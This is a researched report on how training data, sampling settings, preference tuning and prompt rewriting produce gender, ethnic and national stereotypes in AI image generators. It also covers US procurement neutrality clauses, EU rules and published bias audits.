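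Agencies have since had to write the principles into contracts. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued a clause to implement the Vought memo. It defines neutrality as not systematically favouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, and requires contractors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". One suggested method is the prompt pair, in which a tester changes one detail, such as the party named in a question, and compares the answers. The department defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness", but "unfairness" could be judged by any of the three standards.

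The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, began with stricter language. Under its June draft, contractors "must not intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" through training data, system prompts or other means, as quoted by the law firm Venable (2026). CGP (2026), a contractors' group, objected that most contractors only use or integrate someone else's model and generally can't guarantee its neutrality. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that raised concerns about the draft, according to Will (2026).

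The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it mostly omits the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedded judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", which the quoted terms don't define, and can suspend a model at any time.

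The order itself is still in force. On 20 October, one day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Each part of the department may adapt the wording, so a company could face different definitions of neutrality from different federal customers.

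### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act covers private as well as public uses of AI and deals with bias mainly through data. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. A general-purpose image generator wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU delayed them to December 2027 (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*). The delay was part of a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June. Raposo, a critic who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly bought time (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

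Labelling rules have developed faster. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies that make or use AI have had to label authentic-looking generated content since 2 August 2026. *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, from the news digest BriefTea, gives the date as 2 December, possibly because some systems had longer to comply.

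The labelling rule requires a label showing where a picture came from, but sets no standard for what the picture shows. A realistic image of Kampala as a village of thatched huts would comply if it were labelled.

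## Whether the bias enters through training data or product defaults

To stop its image generator from drawing Kampala as a village of huts, a company would first have to find out which part of the product causes this. The training pictures of Uganda might show little besides huts. The settings that turn probabilities into a picture might favour the most common version, or a language model might have added huts to the prompt. Researchers have examined all three possibilities, though rarely in the same system.

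### Whose pictures are in the training data

Because companies say little about their training data, outsiders audit public collections instead. The best known is LAION, a family of datasets that pair pictures from the web with their captions. Developers used it to train the open image model Stable Diffusion.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as a house, a road or a wedding dress, from LAION and two other English collections. They used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to. Of the captions that named a place, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Only 3.8% referred to Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people, and 1.8% to South America. In LAION, the number of captions about a country correlated strongly with the size of its economy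 (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with its population (0.26).

Part of this gap comes from collecting captions in English. South America's share rose to 26.4% in the Spanish captions, so a developer could narrow the gap by collecting captions in more languages.

More pictures of a country don't necessarily show more of its life. Norway appears more often than Mexico in LAION, but its pictures are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges. Across countries, the number of pictures and their variety were only moderately correlated (0.54). Like Egypt, Norway is therefore a problem for the coverage view.

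Text collections are skewed too. Basu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of two question-answering datasets, which overrepresented English-speaking and wealthier countries.

The largest audit of people in training data is *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). It used software to label the apparent sex and ethnicity of about 200 million people in one version of LAION. The software labelled roughly 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. It labelled 28% as White, about four times as many as the next largest group, Black people, and couldn't assign an ethnicity to more than half. These labels are rough. When two people checked a sample, they agreed with each other only slightly more than with the software.

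The captions also introduce associations between crime and particular groups. Among pictures whose captions contained crime-related words, people who looked Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as in the collection overall. Black people appeared 51% more often and White people 22% less often. A model trained on these pairs could learn to connect crime with a group even if no caption stated the connection.

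### What captions leave out

People who write captions skip what seems obvious. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) say that someone posting a picture of a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. They estimate that only 0.1% of LAION's captions describe where one object is in relation to another. Enlarging the collection doesn't help much, because the people writing the extra captions have the same habit. The study tested counting, space, time and negation, not social groups, but other audits have found similar omissions for places and sex.

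Basu and colleagues found that 55% of the LAION captions they examined named no place. The figure was 85% for living rooms and 20% for flags. A model therefore learns what "a living room" looks like mostly from pictures whose captions name no country, and those pictures probably shape what it draws when a user doesn't name one. Nobody knows where most of them were taken, so the 48% figure for the three English-speaking countries, which covers only captions that named a place, could understate or overstate the true skew.

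Captions also mention sex more often when it is unexpected. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports that captions stated the sex of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. This can make a model seem to have amplified a skew that it only reproduced. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those that Stable Diffusion drew. However, a prompt that just asks for an engineer resembles captions that don't mention sex, and women also made up only 10% of the engineers in the training pictures with those captions.

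Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for 62 occupations, measuring how much further the generated pictures were from an even split than the training pictures were.

| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state sex | 8.66 |
| Only captions that don't state sex and are worded most like the prompts | 4.35 |

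Using the captions themselves as prompts reduced the gap to 0.68 points. That figure understates the model's bias, since most of the captions stated the person's sex. For captions that didn't, the gap was 2.05 points. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from differences between the prompts and the captions, although users who ask for an engineer still get few images of women.

Girrbach and colleagues estimated how well training data predicts a model's bias. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they compared the share of women in training pictures captioned with that word to the share in pictures generated from it. A straight line fitted to the results accounted for about 64% of the variation in two early versions of Stable Diffusion. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the figure ranged from 57% to 71% depending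 on the test pictures. They summarise these figures as 60–70% of gender bias. Their results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few pictures captioned with these words showed people who weren't White.

The 60–70% figure measures how well the data predicts which words lean male or female, not the share of the bias that comes from data. If a model doubled every lean in its training data, a straight line would fit the relationship perfectly, and the data would "explain" 100% of a bias that the model had made twice as large. The unexplained part could also come from data, for example through words that often appear near each other.

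### How sampling can amplify a skew

Basu and colleagues found a case where the training data was more varied than the output. The training pictures of cars in India showed many kinds of vehicle, but Stable Diffusion tended to draw old, dilapidated ones. Across all the countries and objects they tested, real pictures were 2.7 times as varied as generated ones. They suggest this is partly because the generated pictures were often close-ups. The way a model turns probabilities into output can also remove variety.

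Whether a language model's bias comes from its training data or its product defaults depends partly on a setting called temperature. Suppose a model writing a story about a nurse gives "she" a 70% chance and "he" a 30% chance. At a temperature of 1, the software uses those chances as they are. At any other temperature T, it raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, giving 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. A temperature of one-third cubes them, giving about 93% and 7% after rescaling. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always writes "she".

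The training data and the model are the same in each case. A company that lowers the temperature to make answers more dependable also makes male nurses rarer in those answers, probably without intending to. Raising the temperature again can make the text incoherent. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows a two-sentence story written at a temperature of 1.4 that begins normally and breaks down into fragments of computer code.

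### Guidance in image models

Diffusion models have a comparable setting called guidance, which makes a picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the model makes two predictions of the noise to remove, one with the prompt and one without it. The software then exaggerates the difference between them. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) gives the formula as (1 + β) × the prediction with the prompt − β × the prediction without it, where a larger β means stronger guidance.

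Guidance makes a model choose pictures roughly in proportion to how common they are overall, multiplied by a power of how well they match the prompt. Temperature raises the whole probability to a power, whereas guidance raises only the match with the prompt. As a simplified example, suppose 70% of the doctors a model depicts would be men without extra guidance, and guidance then squares the match.

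| Men's share of all the model's pictures of people | Men's share of doctors after guidance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 58% |

If men and women are equally common overall, guidance has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. If men are as common among people in general as among doctors, being male doesn't make a picture more doctor-like, so guidance doesn't change the ratio. It can even reduce the skew, as in the last row. Guidance exaggerates whatever is distinctive about the prompt. Pyramids are far more common in pictures of Egypt than in pictures generally, so guidance presumably makes them appear too often when the prompt is Egypt.

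*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how guidance first pulls a picture towards the overall average, then towards the most common types, and finally removes variation within each type. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising guidance from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered two standard measures of variety.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) tested the effect on images of people by generating faces for 33 occupations at five guidance settings in three models, including the recent FLUX.2. The share of women changed with the setting, and for some occupations the imbalance was extreme even within the recommended range. An audit at one setting may therefore not hold for the same model at another. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the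 method, had already warned that losing variety could have negative effects where parts of the data are underrepresented.

### Tuning on human preferences

When developers tune a language model on people's judgements, the training program rewards answers that raters would prefer and penalises the model for straying too far from its original behaviour. Slocum and colleagues proved that, in theory, the best solution to this problem gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability × p^(1/β). Here p is the share of raters who prefer the answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. (This β is unrelated to the one for guidance.)

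Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to at least the tenth power. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that started out equally likely, a β of 0.1 gives that answer a probability of 99.9999%, so the answer that the other 20% preferred almost never appears.

Actual training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum, but Slocum and colleagues saw the same tendency in practice. They tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, and used it to generate 100 short stories about a doctor and a close relative. The stories often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Some narrowing is useful, though, because following the majority of raters helps remove random error. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the tuning data, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to such error.

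Tuning can also make it harder for users to override a default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three language models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer fitted it rather than because they refused. Extra training on recognition restored much of the lost ability. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, while real products are trained for many goals, so it shows what tuning can do rather than what it has done to any particular chatbot.

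Further training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied compared with the target and others not varied enough, depending on the model and the data, and that training on suitable examples can correct either problem. For models that learn from preferences rather than examples, the paper cites evidence that raters favour more typical answers over equally correct alternatives, so even a perfect measure of their preferences would favour the typical answer.

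### What rewriting adds to a prompt

Some products use a tuned language model to rewrite prompts, and that model may decide what a scene contains before the image model starts. Urman and colleagues built a test called WORLDVIEW to examine this step. It covers 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", across 14 areas of life including housing, politics and religion. Each subject appears once in English with no country named, and in 31 other versions that each name a country or region and are written in a language used there, for a total of 8,960 prompts. Some places appear more than once, such as Morocco, which has Arabic and French versions.

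The researchers sent the prompts to OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and collected the rewritten versions. For GPT-Image-1.5, they could choose the rewriting model, and they used a small one, GPT-5.4-nano, to save money. A larger model might have rewritten the prompts differently.

They first measured how much naming a country changed the rewritten text. Software converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The markedness score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the versions with and without a country. It is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and rises as the texts diverge.

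When users named no country, all three systems wrote something closer to their description of the United States than to that of any other country. The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31, where a lower score means a closer match. The United Kingdom followed at 0.24 to 0.35, while Finland, prompted in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL·E 3.

A description of a Finnish living room should differ from a generic one, so a high score isn't necessarily a fault. Translation may also explain some of the differences, because the American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline. It can't easily explain the whole ranking, though, because Germany had the third-lowest score with prompts in German.

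The flattening score is meant to detect whether a system adds the same few things to every subject. It averages two shares: the proportion of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to a given country, and the proportion of the 280 prompts that received at least one of that country's ten most distinctive words. For the Swiss versions, only about 15–22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but most prompts received at least one of the top ten words. Shares of 18% and 90%, for example, would give a score of 0.54.

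Switzerland and the Nordic countries scored highest. The Swiss versions consistently scored above 0.48, and Finland prompted in Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5. These countries are rich, so wealth evidently doesn't prevent this kind of flattening. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

The table lists the five most distinctive words that each system added for four of the countries.

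| Country and prompt language | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake |
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas |
| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, talavera, mural, tacos | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera |
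| United States (English) | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |

A galabeya is a long robe, koshary is a dish of rice and lentils, and a felucca is a sailing boat. Papel picado is cut-paper decoration, and talavera is glazed pottery. The additions for Finland appeared even in prompts about advertising, politics and family life. Urman and colleagues say Mexico was reduced to words such as "sombrero", "mariachi", "cactus" and "tacos". This description fits DALL·E 3 best, because neither sombreros nor mariachi bands were in GPT-Image-1.5's top ten. "Pyramid" ranked first for Egypt in all three systems.

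### Testing whether the rewriting causes the clichés

In the three commercial systems, between 33% and 46% of the most distinctive features in the pictures were also among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. This overlap doesn't prove that the rewriting put those features there. If a pyramid appears in both the rewritten prompt and the picture, for example, the image model might have drawn one anyway. The other features may have come from the image model or from less distinctive words in the rewritten prompts.

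To separate the effects of training data from those of product defaults, Urman and colleagues used two open image models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They gave each model both the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, keeping everything else the same. Another AI model then described each picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

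With rewritten prompts, the average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux. The increase was largest for the United Kingdom, at 34% in SDXL and 52% in Flux. Some country scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so they are probably sums. The increases are still informative, but the scores aren't comparable with those for the rewritten text.

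In Flux, the word "union", as in Union Jack, appeared in 12% of descriptions of British pictures when the pictures were made from the original prompts, and in 40% when they were made from the rewritten prompts. Rewriting also raised the share of Australian pictures described as having deserts from none to 14%, and the share of American ones described as "suburban" from 2% to 13%. In each image model, rewriting made 13 to 15 such words significantly more common and only one or two less common.

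India was a partial exception. Both image models drew clichés from the original prompts, including bindis (forehead marks), dhotis (wrapped garments) and curry. Rewriting the prompts added others, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. But the word "unpaved" appeared in 7% of SDXL's Indian pictures from the original prompts and in none from the rewritten ones. Someone who objects to pictures of India as poor might prefer the rewritten version despite the added clichés.

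The experiment is good evidence that rewriting causes many of the clichés for these four countries, but it doesn't directly test Finland, Egypt or Mexico, where the added words are most striking. The researchers also ran a smaller test on Switzerland, comparing pictures from prompts in German, French or Italian, from the same prompts in English with "in Switzerland" added, and from rewritten versions of the English prompts. Rewriting added lederhosen and fondue, while changing the language mostly added unrelated things such as billboards and stovetops.

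### The language of the prompt

Other languages have a stronger effect. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, asked seven open image models for pictures of people from 171 cultural groups, using prompts in 14 languages. They could ask for a German person in Finnish, for example, and see whether the picture looked more German or more Finnish.

Their score is a picture's similarity to the average picture of the group named in the prompt, minus its similarity to the average picture for the prompt's language. A negative score means the language had more influence than the meaning. Six of the seven models had negative average scores, and all six leaned strongly towards the language in at least two of the 14 languages. "Strongly" here means in the lowest quarter of all the results, which is a relative threshold that some results will always meet.

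The pictures themselves are more persuasive. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, whatever nationality the user asked for, and one Stable Diffusion model drew trees in more than 68% of its pictures from Finnish prompts. When prompted in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, Stable Diffusion 3 included features such as sand or bush in over 20% of its pictures. Almost a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures from Chinese prompts were described as containing blood.

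This effect probably starts in the training data. Basu and colleagues found that captions in a given language mostly refer to countries where people speak it, so a model trained on little Finnish may learn only to associate Finnish words with Finnish scenery. Consistent with this, Holtermann and colleagues found that AltDiffusion, a model trained on several languages, usually followed the meaning of the prompt, but was drawn towards the prompt's language when that was Hindi, Amharic or Finnish, which its developers hadn't explicitly trained it on. In two other models, the effect grew stronger in the later layers of the text encoder, the component that processes the prompt.

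Commercial products may avoid part of this problem. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 translated every prompt into English while rewriting it, so their image models received no Finnish text. The Finnish user still got images with snow because the rewriting added it to the prompt.

### How much each stage contributes

Training data accounts for most of the pattern linking sex and occupation in early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the model added little in like-for-like comparisons. Prompt rewriting adds a large share of the national clichés produced by English-language prompts in the British, Australian and American cases, and a smaller share in India's. Guidance and tuning can both reduce variety, but nobody has measured how much of the stereotyping in a current commercial product either one causes.

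These findings can't be combined to estimate what percentage of bias comes from training data and what percentage from product defaults, because they cover different models, biases and measures. There may not even be a single correct split. If the rewritten prompt includes a pyramid and the image model would have drawn one anyway, removing the pyramid requires both switching off the rewriting and retraining the model. A researcher who tested one stage at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

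Settling this would require an experiment that varies the stages together in one system. A team could train two copies of an open image model, one on ordinary web data and one on data rebalanced by country and sex. It would run each copy with rewriting on and off, with weak and strong guidance, and with prompts in English and in a local language, which makes 16 combinations. To include tuning, it would also need tuned and untuned versions of the rewriting model. Generating ten pictures of each of WORLDVIEW's 280 subjects for all 16 combinations would require 44,800 pictures per country. That is manageable, given that Girrbach and colleagues generated 742,000 for their study, but training the second copy would be expensive.

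OpenAI or Google could settle the question about rewriting in commercial products with an easier test, by letting outside researchers send the same prompts to its current image model with the rewriting switched off.

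## Communities in generated images

Researchers can check whether generated images reflect who does a job, because governments publish figures on this. They can therefore test a claim often made in defense of skewed pictures, that an image model only mirrors the world and will show mostly male mechanics if most mechanics are men. The claim is harder to test for how a picture portrays someone. For example, there is no official figure for how often women should smile in portraits.

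### The first audits

The best-known audits date from 2023. Federico Bianchi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 and reported some cases of "near-total stereotype amplification", according to the news site The Decoder. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues examined images of 150 occupations from Stable Diffusion and other models and found that men and white people dominated, according to Gupta and Brown's *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026). Bloomberg compared Stable Diffusion's images of workers with US labour figures. Developers have since replaced the versions tested in all three audits, so the results are weak evidence of what a user would get today.

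In both these audits and later ones, the people in the generated images don't exist, so auditors can't ask them about their sex or ethnicity. Auditors can only record how a person looks to a viewer or to software, as *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) explains.

### Generated workers and real ones

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) asked 13 commercial models for one picture of a worker in each of 75 jobs, without mentioning sex. The table compares the results with the US workforce. A model counts as more lopsided if its pictures were further from an even split of men and women than the real workers were.

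| Jobs | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures | Models more lopsided than the workforce | Models less lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 dominated by men | 81% | 93% | 11 | 2 |
| 25 dominated by women | 17% | 23% | 4 | 9 |
| 25 with no strong stereotype | 50% | 68% | 13 | 0 |

No model reversed the real gender skew in jobs dominated by men or by women. The paper says that the models showed too few men in jobs dominated by women, but its own percentages show slightly too many. On average, the models overrepresented men in all three groups, which widened the skew in men's jobs, narrowed it slightly in women's jobs, and created one where the workforce was balanced.

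Contreras also scored each model on how far it exaggerated the real skew. If 80% of the workers in a group of jobs are men, the real skew is 30 points from an even split. A model that drew 95% men would be 45 points from even, exaggerating the skew by 50%. Averaged over men's and women's jobs, 11 models exaggerated the skew, with Runway's Gen-4 the highest at 44%. Amazon's Titan reduced the skew by 14% and its Nova Canvas by 59%.

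Gen-4's nearly even split between men and women overall hid a sharp divide by occupation. It drew men in 47% of all its pictures, but in 96% of those showing male-dominated jobs and 4% of those showing female-dominated jobs. Nova Canvas performed best by the standard of equal representation, but it didn't match the actual workforce either, drawing men in only 64% of pictures of jobs where they hold 81% of the posts.

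These scores are rough because each group has only 25 pictures. A single picture moves a model's score by about six points, and three of the 11 models that exaggerated the skew scored below eight. Titan refused nine of the prompts, mostly those asking for authority figures. Contreras works for Aymara, whose software wrote the prompts and judged the pictures. Contreras also used chatbots to look up the labour figures.

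Gupta and Brown audited fewer jobs but generated far more pictures of each. They gave 20 job titles to four versions of Stable Diffusion, using five phrasings, and made 100 pictures per job with each version, for a total of 8,000. Software labelled 76% of the people as men. The table shows six of the jobs and lists the newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, separately where its results differed sharply.

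| Job | Women in the US workforce | Women in the pictures | Compared with the real skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 22% | 0–3% | Exceeded it |
| Scientist | 48% | 1–18% | Greatly exceeded it |
| Pilot | 9% | 12–20% in older versions, 2% in the newest | Fell short, then exceeded it |
| Nurse | 87% | 58–65% | Fell short of it |
| Teacher | 74% | 17–24% in older versions, 55% in the newest | Reversed it, then fell short |
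| Hair stylist | 92% | 30–48% | Reversed it |

The older versions drew a majority of women in only two to four of the ten jobs that the researchers classed as historically female, and the newest did so in seven. A general lean towards men fits these results better than mirroring the workforce or exaggerating stereotypes. A model that mirrored the workforce would not turn hair stylists into men, and neither would one that exaggerated stereotypes, since the stereotypical hair stylist is presumably a woman. A general lean towards men also fits Contreras's averages.

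The two audits still differ on how strong that lean is. The commercial models mostly showed women in jobs held mainly by women, while the older versions of Stable Diffusion often did not. Commercial products may include extra steps, such as prompt revision, that change who appears in the images, but neither audit tested this.

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared the output of five models with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency and also found systematic bias. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025), a study in nine languages found that image models both reproduce and magnify gender bias.

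*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) includes everyday activities, objects and places. The researchers ran 3,217 prompts that didn't specify anyone's sex through five open models and kept 2.29 million usable pictures. In these pictures, women made up about 88% of the people caring for babies and 3% of those mowing lawns. Those figures could crudely reflect who usually does these chores. That explanation is weaker for computer games, where women made up only 9% of the players. The researchers cite evidence that the idea of the typical gamer as male is largely a stereotype.

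### Portraits without a job title

The lean towards men disappears in some requests for a plain portrait. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) asked for portraits of a "person" with no adjective, as well as of "warm" and "competent" people. They ran each prompt 64 times on each of three systems in March and April 2025.

| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 | All three |
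|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 48% women | 88% | 84% | 73% |
| Warm person | 45% | 81% | 88% | 71% |
| Competent person | 28% | 0% | 42% | 23% |

Compared with the plain prompt, "warm" made almost no difference to how many women appeared, while "competent" removed most of them, and all of them in Stable Diffusion. Without the plain prompt for comparison, each word would seem to pull the images towards one sex.

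When the prompt said only "person", two of the systems heavily overrepresented women, who are about half of the population. Image models therefore do not always treat a man as the default person. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that companies' earlier attempts to reduce bias may have caused the overrepresentation.

Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, found that generated portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics almost exclusively showed older white men. The portraits came from Midjourney as it was in 2023, which is now several versions out of date.

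### Who is missing

Generated images of scientists often show older people, but generated news images rarely do. For *Pixels of Prejudice*, a study from City St George's, University of London, Elhosary (2025) used DALL·E 3 in August 2024 to make 1,200 images on seven news topics, including poverty, migration and global health. When the prompt didn't state an age, only 6% of images showed older people, and children never appeared unless requested. Even prompts about patients produced young, healthy-looking people.

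Overweight people were almost entirely absent from the generated images. When prompts gave no ethnicity, 60% of the images showed people who looked Western and 4% showed people who looked Asian, though Asia has more than half of the world's population. When prompts did not specify sex, women appeared in 25% of the images.

These percentages are less reliable than they would be with 1,200 distinct pictures. The four pictures from each prompt were nearly identical, so the effective sample is closer to 300. Elhosary also wrote 230 of the 300 prompts in response to biases in earlier pictures, to see whether different wording would help. A journalist who typed ordinary requests might have got a higher or lower percentage of men.

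In *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, Leaver and Srdarov of Curtin University looked at who was missing from AI-generated images of Australia. They gave 55 short prompts to five image tools in May 2024 and collected about 700 images. The prompt "An Australian mother" usually produced a white, blonde woman at home with a baby, except in Adobe Firefly, which produced only Asian women. None of the tools produced an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander mother unless the prompt specified one.

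The absence of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people from the images is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. They make up about 4% of Australians, and the researchers had around a dozen images per prompt. Most sets of that size would include none of them even if the tools matched the population exactly.

### How the people who appear are shown

The same tools drew a different kind of house when the prompt mentioned Aboriginal people. Meta AI drew "an Australian's house" as a brick suburban house with a lawn and a swimming pool, but "an Aboriginal Australian's house" as a grass-roofed hut on red dirt with a fire pit in front. Leaver and Srdarov saw the same contrast in every tool they tested. They chose not to publish the pictures of "typical Aboriginal Australian families", partly because the tools might have used images of people who have died.

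Adobe Stock, which sells pictures to publishers and designers, hosted generated images labelled "Indigenous Australians" that critics said didn't resemble Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people (McMullan and Stasiuk, 2025, *How AI images are ‘flattening’ Indigenous cultures*). Some of the figures had culturally meaningless body markings. Okely explains in *The problem with AI generated images* that each language group has its own designs, which carry sacred knowledge, and that strict rules govern who may use them.

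Elhosary found some of the sharpest contrasts in images of poverty. DALL·E 3 responded to "poor person" with four pictures of distressed Black men and to "poor woman" with distressed Black women, but its unemployed people looked Western. A request for a poor family in a food line first produced dark-skinned people in tattered clothes. Adding the word "hopeful" changed them into well-groomed people with lighter skin and blue eyes. Someone could defend the images of poor Black people as a reflection of reality because much of the world's extreme poverty is in Africa, but poverty statistics would not explain the change that "hopeful" produced.

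The finding matters for aid charities, which share some of newspapers' reasons for using generated pictures. Elhosary notes that such pictures cost very little and can protect the anonymity of people such as abuse survivors. A charity that used one in an appeal would avoid exposing a real family, but a short prompt would probably produce a despairing Black figure, whichever country the appeal was for. Elhosary studied news pictures, so the study does not show how often charities publish images like these.

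Generated images showed refugees differently depending on where they came from. A prompt about the Syrian refugee crisis produced an image of a shaggy man holding a child in a dusty place, while the Ukrainian version produced one of a mother in a clean, orderly scene. A prompt for refugee women fleeing in a small boat produced an image of women sitting still while men rowed.

Differences between men and women are subtler in ordinary portraits. Weinmann and colleagues measured 768 portraits, half from the prompt "man" and half from "woman". Women tilted their heads by 7.7 degrees on average, compared with 5.6 for men, and among people who smiled, women smiled more intensely. Men's faces filled more of the frame. Psychologists associate these features with lower status for women. The differences varied by system. DALL·E 3 showed all of them, but Midjourney showed no significant difference in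 head tilt. *Strike a POSE* (2026), an audit of how four open models depict 20 jobs, found that the images showed men at work more often than women with the same job.

Attractiveness allows a firmer test of whether generated images mirror reality, because researchers can compare generated faces with photographs. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), Alvero, Dennison and colleagues collected 51,300 faces from 27 systems. Their prompts named a job, a sex and an ethnic or national group but did not mention looks. They scored the faces with software trained to predict human ratings. On both main measures, white faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian faces in every system.

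Such software could favour white faces, so the team also ran it on photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standardised units in photographs and 0.61 in generated pictures. On the other, it was 0.38 and 0.74. The software may well be biased, but that alone would produce about the same gap in both sets of images.

Models also misrepresent what people do together. In *Culture in Action*, Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) tested six models, including GPT-Image-1 and Google's Nano Banana, on 576 activities from 16 countries. One was an Indonesian hand game called "elephant ant man", which resembles rock-paper-scissors. A common automatic score rated a picture with elephants higher than a more faithful one. Across the six models, pictures contained 4–8% more of the expected features for countries in the Global North than for those in the Global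 South. However, language models, which may be more accurate about northern customs, wrote the lists of expected features.

### Disability and caste

A picture can show a disability only through visible signs, such as a wheelchair, and autism generally has none. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, which tried to measure 11 kinds of stereotype. They wrote three prompts for each scene, for example a neutral one, "A person sprinting on a track field", and two that specified a Black or a white sprinter. A second AI model then judged which of the two specific versions the neutral picture resembled.

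This worked acceptably for sex and age but failed for disability. In the 18 disability scenes, the image model Qwen-Image showed both requested versions only 4–6% of the time, depending on the judge. The judges couldn't assign 87–96% of the neutral pictures to either version. A low count of disability stereotypes would therefore not show that a model avoids them. Dai and colleagues found the same problem with scenes about sexual orientation, nationality and social class, and labelled all four kinds as diagnostic cases.

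Caste is not among the 11 kinds, which come from two existing collections of stereotypes. An audit of caste in India would have the same difficulty, since a person's face doesn't show their caste. Auditors could instead put caste names into prompts and record the clothes, houses and work that the model adds, much as Leaver and Srdarov did with houses in Australia. They would need Indian reviewers from several castes, because an outsider could easily miss what a particular job or style of dress implies.

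### Whether newer systems do better

Gender balance in Stable Diffusion's images worsened before it improved. Gupta and Brown found that men made up 77% of the people drawn by versions 1.5 and 2.1, 81% in the later SDXL, and 70% in version 3 Medium. SDXL was widely used, so many people who upgraded to it got images that skewed further towards men. From the earliest of these versions to the latest, the share of people who looked white rose from 57% to 62%.

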